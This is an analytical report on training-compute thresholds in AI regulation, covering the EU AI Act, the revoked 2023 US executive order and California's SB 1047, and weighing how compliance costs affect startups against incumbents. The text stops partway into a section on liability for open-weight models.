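# Training-compute thresholds in AI regulation and their effect on market entry

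## How a compute threshold works, and how it could help or hurt newcomers

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, above which a developer takes on legal duties. These may include notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents. Developers below the threshold have fewer duties or none. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set one at 10^26, ten times higher, and California, New York and Illinois have written the same figure into state law. California's act, SB 53, adds a revenue test, which limits the heavier duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

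Critics say compute thresholds burden challengers and protect incumbents, the companies that already sell models at or near the best available performance. Defenders reply that a high threshold exempts newcomers by design, because few companies trying to enter that market use that much compute to train a model. Much of the disagreement is about how much it costs to train a model that reaches the threshold, and how that compares with the cost of complying with the rule.

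### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP here always means a count of operations, while chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second.

For a language model there is a standard estimate. The model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into word-pieces called tokens. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so that

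C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. With 17 trillion tokens the same model would come to 1.02 × 10^25 and fall just over it. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for any one token. For these, N counts only the active part, and a model that is enormous on disk can have quite modest training compute.

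A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take about 53,000 chips. It would take more in practice, because no real training run uses its chips at full capacity.

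Lawmakers have to decide which operations count toward the threshold. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then improve it with further rounds, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. Under a recital of the EU act, all of this counts, as does the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and that downstream companies repeat it many times on the same base model, so counting it would subject far more firms to the rules for little gain in accuracy. The choice matters to newcomers, many of whom start by modifying someone else's model. However, the 1 percent figure dates from 2024, before leading developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, so it is less reliable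 now.

### What each line costs in dollars

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a March 2024 blog post, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of reaching the two main thresholds. Clark based the estimate on the Nvidia H100, then the newest chip, which does about 2,000 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent efficiency, each chip does 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take 3.47 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million at $2 per chip-hour. Clark then added 50 percent for bugs, cluster failures and "general screwups", which brought the totals to $10.4 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26. With that allowance, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 takes about 5.2 million H100-hours, or 2,400 chips running for three months.

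Clark's method still works with a different price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions with specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table multiplies Clark's chip-hours by each price. It also includes 10^23, the lower threshold that the 2023 executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

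| Line | H100-hours, with Clark's allowance | At Clark's $2.00 | At $2.74 (transactions) | At $3.53 (advertised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 52,000 | $0.10 million | $0.14 million | $0.18 million |
| 10^25 | 5.2 million | $10.4 million | $14 million | $18 million |
| 10^26 | 52 million | $104 million | $143 million | $184 million |

These figures are rough. They cover only the final training run and exclude salaries and earlier experiments. A developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic would also pay about twice as much, because the same chip runs at about half the speed. Still, the order of magnitude is clear enough to show that a well-funded startup can pay for a run at the EU threshold out of a single investment round, while a run at the US threshold requires a company that can spend at least $100 million on one model.

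Crossing the thresholds has not become cheaper since Clark wrote. Clark's $2 price included an assumed bulk discount. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, puts one-year H100 contracts in the first quarter of 2024 at $2.50 to $3.10 an hour, and the transaction price of October 2026 falls within that range. In between, the price fell and then recovered. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the one-year contract price rose from a low of $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, as demand for running AI models outgrew the supply of chips.

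Renting newer chips has not saved much money either. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives prices from the trading platform Ornn for 7 September 2026 of $3.28 an hour for the H100 and $6.75 for the much newer B200. Nvidia rates the B200 at a little over twice the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so switching saved a renter perhaps a tenth of the cost per operation. The market may be turning again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that by late November sellers had servers they could not find customers for and rental rates were slipping.

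Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating "far more companies/AI systems" than it had expected when it drafted the law. Very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single run by early 2024, Clark reasoned, but many had spent more than $10 million, including some in Europe. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral had already passed 10^25 with its Mistral Large model.

For AI systems, the trend in model counts favors Clark's view. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler identified four models above 10^25, one officially reported and three estimated, and thought there might be a handful more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites a count of 24 by the end of 2024, from the research group Epoch AI. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, and the upper ends of the forecast ranges are 306 and 148, respectively. However,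 the number of models is a poor guide to the number of companies, because one incumbent can release several large models a year. A sevenfold rise in models could come almost entirely from firms the regulator already knows.

### Compute as a first filter

Governments worry about what a model can do, and Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities with greater potential for harm. Compute is also a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's design and the amount of data. An outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works.

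A large part of the case for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before training begins. A developer can estimate compute from the training plan, whereas a test of abilities needs a trained model. A company planning a run on thousands of chips has to make that estimate anyway for its budget. A government can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft, that would come too late if it waited for test results.

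Training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run at 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one at 10^26 about $70 million, close to Clark's figures before the allowance for mishaps. A high enough threshold therefore doesn't cover startups, small businesses or academic groups, so they need no separate exemption.

They concede that compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates with prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, and each link is loose. Some large models may be harmless and some small ones dangerous. Improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. By that estimate, the hypothetical model above, pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and legally below the EU threshold, could perform like an unimproved model well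 above it. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability.

They conclude from this that crossing a compute threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, along with a few precautions that a developer may drop if the tests find no problems. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs. A rule that requires a notice and test results costs a small newcomer much less than one that requires the full list of safeguards for every model above the threshold.

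### Three hypotheses about newcomers

A newcomer here is a company trying to start selling models that perform close to the best available, either by training from scratch or by modifying another company's model. There are three broad accounts of how a compute threshold affects newcomers.

Under the entrenchment hypothesis, the rule is a barrier to entry, which is a cost that newcomers must bear and that incumbents do not face or can bear more easily. If the hypothesis is correct, newcomers above the threshold would spend a noticeably larger share of their budgets on compliance than incumbents do. Some newcomers would keep their training runs just below the threshold, and others would leave a market or delay their release there. The rule may add little to incumbents' costs, because several of them wrote safety policies and hired testing teams before any law required it. Those companies already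 pay for some of the required work, while a newcomer has to start from nothing.

The exemption hypothesis predicts that, because newcomers' models are smaller, nearly all the companies under the duties are large, and newcomers grow below the threshold without changing their plans to suit it. A threshold might even help newcomers slightly, since their biggest rivals bear a cost that they don't. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts this narrow reach among the main advantages of regulating by compute, because runs below the threshold do not face the same burden and only a few companies can manage a frontier run, once or twice a year.

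According to the irrelevance hypothesis, compliance costs are too small to matter beside the cost of chips and staff. Belfield agrees, expecting compliance to be a small fraction of the cost of development. If the hypothesis is right, entry depends on the supply of capital and chips, and nothing unusual happens near the threshold. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives some indirect support. It projected that the rising cost of training might produce an oligopoly at the frontier even without regulation.

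Exemption and irrelevance are easy to confuse because newcomers are unharmed under both. If a legislature lowered the threshold, newcomers no longer below it would lose their protection under exemption, but would hardly notice the change under irrelevance. Exemption is also hard to tell apart from entrenchment, because a newcomer with a model below the threshold may have stopped there to avoid the rule or because it ran out of money, and the two cases look alike from outside. Better evidence is bunching, an unusual number of models or companies just below the threshold, which economists have looked for around size limits in other industries.

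The same hypothesis need not hold for every threshold. A threshold that costs $14 million to reach could easily have different effects from one that costs $143 million.

### A fixed cost against a small training run

The worry about entrenchment arises because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with a rule costs every company $5 million a year for lawyers, safety staff, outside testers and record-keeping. This adds 50 percent to the training bill of a company that trains one $10 million model a year, but 5 percent to that of a company that trains one $100 million model. If the larger company has annual revenue of $500 million, the rule costs it 1 percent of revenue.

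In that example, the compliance cost is fixed and does not grow with the company. Real costs are more complicated. A training run is also only part of what a model costs. CNAS estimated in 2024 that the final run for a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, while the total, including earlier runs and experiments, might be around $100 million. If the smaller company spends $40 million on its model altogether and the larger one spends $400 million, compliance falls to 12.5 percent of the smaller company's spending and 1.25 percent of the larger one's. The smaller company's share is still ten times as large.

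The gap would narrow if compliance costs grew with the model. Larger models may need more testing, and more widely used ones produce more incidents to report. If $2 million of the cost is fixed and the rest equals 3 percent of the cost of the training run, the company with the $100 million run still pays $5 million, or 5 percent, but the one with the $10 million run now pays $2.3 million, or 23 percent. So the entrenchment argument depends on how much of the work is like writing a safety policy, which a company mostly has to do once, regardless of size.

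A developer just above a threshold can have a strong incentive to use slightly less compute. The invented model reaches 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP with 17 trillion tokens of training text. Cutting the text to 16.6 trillion tokens, a reduction of less than 3 percent, brings it down to 9.96 × 10^24 FLOP and saves its developer $5 million a year, with almost no loss in quality. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game because a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. That is true of large cuts, since a company that needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to compete cannot give up two-thirds of it, but a developer close to the threshold loses little quality by moving below it. If companies respond to the rule at all, the effect should appear among models near the threshold.

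The irrelevance hypothesis is more plausible at the 10^26 threshold than at 10^25. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year rental price of an H100 rose by 65 cents an hour. Using Clark's chip-hour figures, that added about $34 million to the cost of a 10^26 run, nearly seven times the hypothetical $5 million compliance cost. A company that can absorb that increase in five months is unlikely to give up because of the compliance cost. At 10^25, the same rise added about $3.4 million, which is less than the compliance cost.

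Belfield was considering larger training runs. He expected frontier training to soon cost billions of dollars, far more than any startup could afford, and assumed that governments would raise the threshold as models grew. A $5 million compliance cost is half of 1 percent of a $1 billion run. The claim that compliance costs are negligible is convincing at that scale, but it does not apply to a company that has only just passed 10^25 FLOP.

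Even without regulation, access to chips may hold newcomers back more than price does. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 the largest AI companies had locked in capacity for four or five years, while smaller ones mostly sought contracts of one to three years. On-demand capacity had sold out, and when SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 chips, half the providers it asked had none left.

### When the line stands still

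A fixed compute threshold can become cheaper to reach over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend resumed, the $14 million run at the EU line would cost $7 million after two years and about $1.4 million after seven. By then, a run at 10^26 operations would cost what one at 10^25 costs now, and the hypothetical compliance bill, if it stayed at $5 million, would be more than three times the cost of the run at the EU line that triggered it. A threshold that exempts newcomers in one decade can therefore entrench incumbents in the next, even if the law doesn't change. Rental prices from 2024 to 2026 suggest that the timing is hard to predict, since demand can keep prices high for years while chips improve.

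Better algorithms, unlike cheaper chips, help a newcomer stay below the threshold. CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Most of that drop comes from algorithms, whose efficiency it estimated doubles every eight to nine months, a 100- to 180-fold gain over the same period. A newcomer can therefore match an older leading model with a fraction of the compute and stay well below the threshold. But if customers insist on the best current models, the newcomer has to keep scaling up, and cheaper chips will let it train models large enough to cross the threshold.

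Regulators who adjust the threshold have to weigh safety against the burden on small companies. Cheaper chips can bring more small companies over the threshold, but they do not make a model of a given size safer, so raising the threshold to spare those companies means accepting more risk, as Heim and Koessler point out. Better algorithms make a model of a given size more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would cover more small companies. The EU act lets the European Commission amend its threshold, and the US order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the American one, but the power to change a threshold does not determine whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that moves automatically, set for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Newcomers who trail the leaders by more than that would always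 be exempt, but eventually so would models as capable as those that first caused concern.

A revenue test eases the problem by measuring ability to pay separately, so that the compute threshold only has to track risk. Take two invented companies that both train past 10^26 operations, one with $40 million in annual revenue and the other with $5 billion. Under a compute threshold alone, each pays $5 million to meet the heavier duties, which is 12.5 percent of revenue for the small company and 0.1 percent for the large one. Adding a revenue threshold of $500 million exempts the small company from those duties and limits the $5 million to at most 1 percent of revenue for any company that bears them. As computation gets cheaper, more companies will cross the compute threshold, but the heavier duties will reach them only once their revenue is high enough. Companies would also have little incentive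 to stay just below the revenue threshold, because hardly any business would turn away customers to save 1 percent of its revenue.

This arrangement leaves a gap in coverage, because an AI company can raise a great deal of money before it sells anything. A startup with $2 billion from investors and no customers could train a model as large and as dangerous as any incumbent's and still count as a small business under the revenue test.

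## The 2023 US executive order: reporting above 10^26 operations

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, which contains the order's compute thresholds, required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies building the largest AI models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, when few if any models on the market had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order therefore provides little evidence of how compute thresholds affect new companies. Three states have since put its main threshold, 10^26 operations, into law.

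### What section 4.2 required

A president generally needs authority from Congress to impose obligations on private companies. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that section 705 of the act lets the president gather information from industry, and that governments had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries relevant to defense. The Commerce Department had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994, but the 2023 order made the reporting continuous.

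The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as designing biological weapons. A company had to report its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), how it guarded the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws. Until the federal standards agency NIST issued guidance on such tests, the company had to report any results it already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and the model's ability to copy itself.

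Under Section 4.2, a developer could train and release a model of any size without a license or approval, as long as it reported what the government asked for. The red-team results did not have to meet any standard.

The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define which models and computing clusters the reporting duty covered. Until then, the order applied it to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

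Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. The threshold was a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast links between the machines. At Clark's figure of 2,000 trillion operations per second for an H100, reaching it would take about 50,000 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $880 million a year. Running at 40 percent efficiency, they would finish a 10^26 run in 29 days. A developer with half as many chips would need two months for the same run, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

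The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US cloud providers would report foreign customers, including newcomers, who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The provisional test was again training with more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster above the size threshold.

### What companies reported

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* confirmed that companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large clusters. It does not name the companies or give their number. Information collected under the Defense Production Act is confidential, so outsiders cannot check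 whether any of them were newcomers.

The best public evidence on models above the threshold is the department's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), published that September. In it, the department wrote that the 10^26 threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April count by Epoch AI. So ten months after the order was issued, few if any models on the market exceeded its main threshold, and the order lasted only four more months. Companies with no model above the threshold could still have to report planned runs, which is why the survey received any answers.

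### The 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

The proposed rule would have replaced the one-off survey with a regular schedule. Every quarter, a company would have to email the bureau if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. The company would have seven days to answer any follow-up requests for clarification. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

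The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and left biological models to a separate survey. It dropped the condition that a cluster sit in a single data center, and raised the minimum speed of links between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also defined a training run to include fine-tuning, and conducting a run of more than 10^26 operations would have triggered reporting. On that wording, a newcomer that modified someone else's large model would have had to report only if its own additional training passed the threshold.

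The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one person.

It gave no estimate in dollars. At an assumed $200 per hour of staff time, 333 hours would cost about $67,000. Clark estimated that a 10^26 run would cost $104 million, so reporting would have added less than 0.1 percent. All 15 companies together would have paid about $1 million, a fifth of the cost to a single company in the previous section's invented example.

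The biological threshold could have been much more burdensome. At Clark's prices, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $104,000, which a university laboratory or a young biotechnology company can afford. If the separate survey had taken as many hours as the main one, the reports would have cost nearly two-thirds as much as the run. The bureau had not published an estimate for that survey, and a shorter questionnaire would have cost less. Still, small organizations were most likely to face a significant cost under this part of the order.

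Under US law, an agency must analyze a rule's effect on small entities unless it certifies that the rule will not significantly affect many of them. The department certified this, reasoning that small entities do not usually have access to so much computing power. It cited federal size standards under which a small business has at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees, with lower limits in some industries. These standards do not count money raised from investors, so the certification was right about ordinary small firms but did not account for well-funded startups, the newcomers most likely to reach the threshold.

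### Objections from industry

Trade groups thought the estimate of hours was far too low. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) says it "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reached a similar conclusion after surveying its members, because the reports would need input from engineers, red-team testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing. The Chamber mistook 333 hours for the most the bureau expected any company to spend. It is the lowest average consistent with the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours in total, which would average 1,000 hours each if only five companies reported.

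None of these groups offered its own estimate. If the true burden were ten times the official estimate, each of the 15 companies would have spent about $670,000 a year, or 0.6 percent of the cost of one 10^26-operation training run.

A third trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), wrote that quarterly reporting might particularly burden "emerging start-ups", including those that wanted to serve national security agencies, and asked for reports once or twice a year instead. It did not name a start-up near the threshold or explain how the requirement would burden a company well below it.

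The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a Washington think tank, argued that some open-source models come from informal groups of contributors in several countries, so it may be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" the weights, yet someone would have to report on their ownership and security. This is a real problem with the wording, but it was mostly hypothetical in 2024 because an informal group would rarely have $100 million for a training run. The Center also objected to using compute to measure risk and wanted thresholds based on performance, which could have applied to smaller developers with unusually capable models.

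According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reporting twice a year and more time to answer questions, while OpenAI asked that the bureau collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither they nor their competitors objected to mandatory reporting itself. Bullock finds this unsurprising because they had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. This fits one part of the entrenchment hypothesis, that the rule would have added little to incumbents' existing work. A newcomer would have had to start from nothing, but the work amounted to a few hundred or perhaps a few thousand hours.

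### Revocation

Much of the opposition to section 4.2 concerned its legal basis. At a June 2024 congressional hearing, recounted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), Republican congressman Jay Obernolte argued that the Defense Production Act was meant for wartime supply chains, which had nothing to do with AI developers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that modern defense depends on technologies such as AI, semiconductors and drones. Bullock thought a lawsuit would probably fail because Congress had widened the act's definition of "national defense" to cover matters such as critical infrastructure. Bullock added that the companies most likely to be able to sue showed no wish to.

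The courts never had to decide the question, because Trump signed Executive Order 14148 on his first day back in office, revoking dozens of Biden's executive actions, including Executive Order 14110. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a group that campaigns for less regulation, welcomed the revocation as removing "red tape" from a young industry.

The reporting rule was still only a proposal. AGORA's online AI policy tracker lists it as not finalized in the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which is based on a copy from mid-November 2024. Two months later, the order that the rule was meant to carry out was revoked, and the quarterly schedule that the trade groups had objected to never began.

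### The export framework's version of the threshold

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration used 10^26 again in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which, unlike the executive order, required licenses. The framework controlled exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of the weights of the most powerful AI models. It did not restrict training a model or selling it within the United States.

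According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the export rule's model threshold exempted models whose weights were already public and closed models less powerful than the best open one, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations. The firm says companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could also export weights to most destinations under an exception. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released a better open model, and a newcomer whose model was less powerful than the best open one would have stayed exempt no matter how much compute it used. Heim and Koessler's moving threshold, set at a fraction of the largest model's compute, would have a similar effect, but the export rule compared models by ability instead of compute.

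This was never tested in practice, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, that it would not enforce the framework. The rule stayed on the books, though news reports and law firms often call the announcement a withdrawal. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule would remain legally in effect until the department formally repealed it. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) reports that the repeal came only in late 2026.

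### What the episode can show about entry

The executive order offered almost no chance to detect signs of entrenchment, such as newcomers stopping just below the threshold. Nearly every model in use was below 10^26 operations, and a shortage of money or chips is enough to explain that. Developers also had little reason to stay below the threshold deliberately, because they would have had to accept a weaker model to save perhaps $67,000 a year in paperwork costs.

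The department's figures support the exemption hypothesis, at least for general models in 2024, because the order covered at most 15 companies, all large or well funded. The figures support the irrelevance hypothesis about equally well, because a small company that crossed the threshold would have spent far less on reporting than on chips. The order therefore cannot show whether newcomers were safe because they were exempt or because the duty was light. The department expected the number of covered companies to grow as the technology spread, unless it updated the thresholds. For biological models, it was doubtful from the start that newcomers would be exempt.

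The order is weak evidence about how stricter laws would affect newcomers. It is not known to have stopped or delayed any, but it ended before many companies reached 10^26 operations, so it does not show that a threshold at that level leaves them unaffected.

### From the order to state law

The order set 10^26 operations only as a provisional threshold. The Commerce Department kept the number when it first proposed its own conditions in September 2024. By then California's legislature had put it into SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later that month. California used the number again in SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois also adopted it. These states attached their own duties to the threshold by statute, so a new president cannot revoke them by executive order.

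## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the startup objection

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations to take reasonable care that their models did not cause a catastrophe, and would have let California's attorney general sue those who failed. The executive order had only required these developers to report information. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The debate is still useful because startups and their investors made the entrenchment argument in detail, and Wiener amended the bill several times in response.

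### The final definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill placed its duties on the "developer", defined as whoever did the training or fine-tuning.

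SB 1047 would have required a developer to have protections against theft, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol before training. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. From 2026 it would also have had to pay for an independent audit every year. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat would have carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost, or 30 percent for a repeat, which is up to $10 million or $30 million for a $100 million training run. The penalty would have grown with the size of the model, but much of the cost of a protocol or an audit would have been fixed.

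At Clark's prices, without the allowance for failed runs, a developer training a model from scratch would reach the compute threshold before the dollar threshold. Training with 10^26 operations cost about $69 million, and a developer could reach 1.4 × 10^26 before spending $100 million. A developer fine-tuning a model would reach the dollar threshold first, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, twice the dollar floor.

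### How the dollar floors got into the bill

The March 2024 draft set no minimum training cost. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or likely to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks. The benchmark clause could have covered much smaller developers. At the rate of algorithmic progress that CNAS estimated, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with about a seventh of the compute, for roughly $15 million at Clark's prices. Such a developer could have avoided most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that its model had no hazardous capabilities.

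| Version | Model trained from scratch | Model fine-tuned from a covered one |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance | Remains the original developer's responsibility, however much others change it |
| Early June | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | Passes to the fine-tuner above 25 percent of the original compute |
| Late June | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | Passes to the fine-tuner at 3 × 10^25 |
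| August (final) | Over 10^26 and over $100 million | Passes to the fine-tuner at 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million |

Wiener (2024) explained in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the $100 million floor came from a commitment to avoid "unintentionally sweeping in startups". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin presented the $10 million floor added in August as a protection for open-source developers that no agency could remove.

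Some supporters thought Wiener had conceded too much. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the $100 million floor had in effect replaced the 10^26 threshold, and that the law would now cover less as computation got cheaper. He also thought it absurd for anyone spending $100 million on one model to claim to be short of money. H100 prices did not fall for long. At the October 2026 transaction price, the floor, before adjustment for inflation, would have been equivalent to about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, closer to the compute threshold than in 2024.

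### Would startups have been covered?

ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed a letter from Y Combinator, a startup investor, opposing the bill. The signatories included healthcare and finance firms, few of which were likely to be planning a $100 million training run. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed version of their case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, before the last round of amendments.

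The firm called the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised more than that to pay for training. But the floor applied to compute spending on a single model, so a startup that had raised $150 million would have had to spend two-thirds of it on one training run to be covered. Wiener overstated the opposite case when he wrote that the floor meant "only large labs, not startups". The bill ignored a developer's size and revenue, so a startup with no customers could have faced the same duties as Google, and the objection was right about a handful of very well-funded newcomers.

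Critics were also unsure what counted toward the $100 million. In *SB 1047*, an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, the speakers asked about earlier training runs, payments for human feedback and the cost of a base model that someone else had trained. The bill's final text settled most of this by counting only the cost of compute, and for a fine-tuned model only the compute used in fine-tuning. It left some doubt about whether abandoned runs counted. That could have mattered to a company near the threshold, because Clark's allowance for mishaps is enough to take the cost of a 10^26 run past $100 million.

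Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law. This was wrong even in August, because the bill made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included lightly modified copies. A startup that adapted a covered model became a developer itself only if its own fine-tuning passed the threshold. The firm was right that the fine-tuning test then had no dollar floor, though reaching the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $21 million.

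The complaint about fixed costs was sound for a newcomer above the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that large companies employ "armies of lawyers" while startups pay outside counsel. The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, the firm's main worry about legal risk, but kept the protocol and the annual audit. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz described most of the requirements as having a policy, publishing it and following it. Andreessen Horowitz did not estimate the cost of compliance. A hypothetical cost of $5 million a year would have been noticeable beside a $100 million training run, but unlikely to decide whether a company entered the market.

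### Fears that the line would move

Investors also worried that a threshold meant for the largest companies would eventually cover startups. Andreessen Horowitz pointed to the falling cost of computation and to a new state agency's power to change the threshold starting in 2027.

In its first reason, the firm misjudged how the dollar floor worked. Cheaper chips bring smaller companies over a pure compute threshold, but with a $100 million floor, cheaper chips let a company train a larger model before the law applies. If the price per operation halved, $100 million would buy 2.9 × 10^26 operations instead of 1.4 × 10^26. The firm also wrote that at least three models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But their developers had trained them from scratch, and the 3 × 10^25 test applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. According to Wiener, no publicly released model had yet passed 10^26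 operations.

The worry about the agency was better founded when the firm raised it than after the August amendment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), noted that the agency could not change the $100 million floor. But the fine-tuning test had no such floor in June, so the agency could in principle have lowered that threshold far enough to cover ordinary startups. The August amendment added a $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Under the final text, lowering the fine-tuning threshold could at most have added companies spending between $10 million and about $21 million on fine-tuning, at Clark's prices. Lowering the 10^26 threshold would have added nobody at those prices, because the $100 million floor already exempted every model below 1.4 × 10^26. A future legislature could still have changed the floors, as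 it can change any statute.

### Liability for models that others modify

The strongest objection to the final text of SB 1047 came from open-weight developers, who publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In a letter reported in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, a group of AI startups argued that a company has little or no control over its model once someone downloads it, yet under the bill would be partly responsible for what others made from it.

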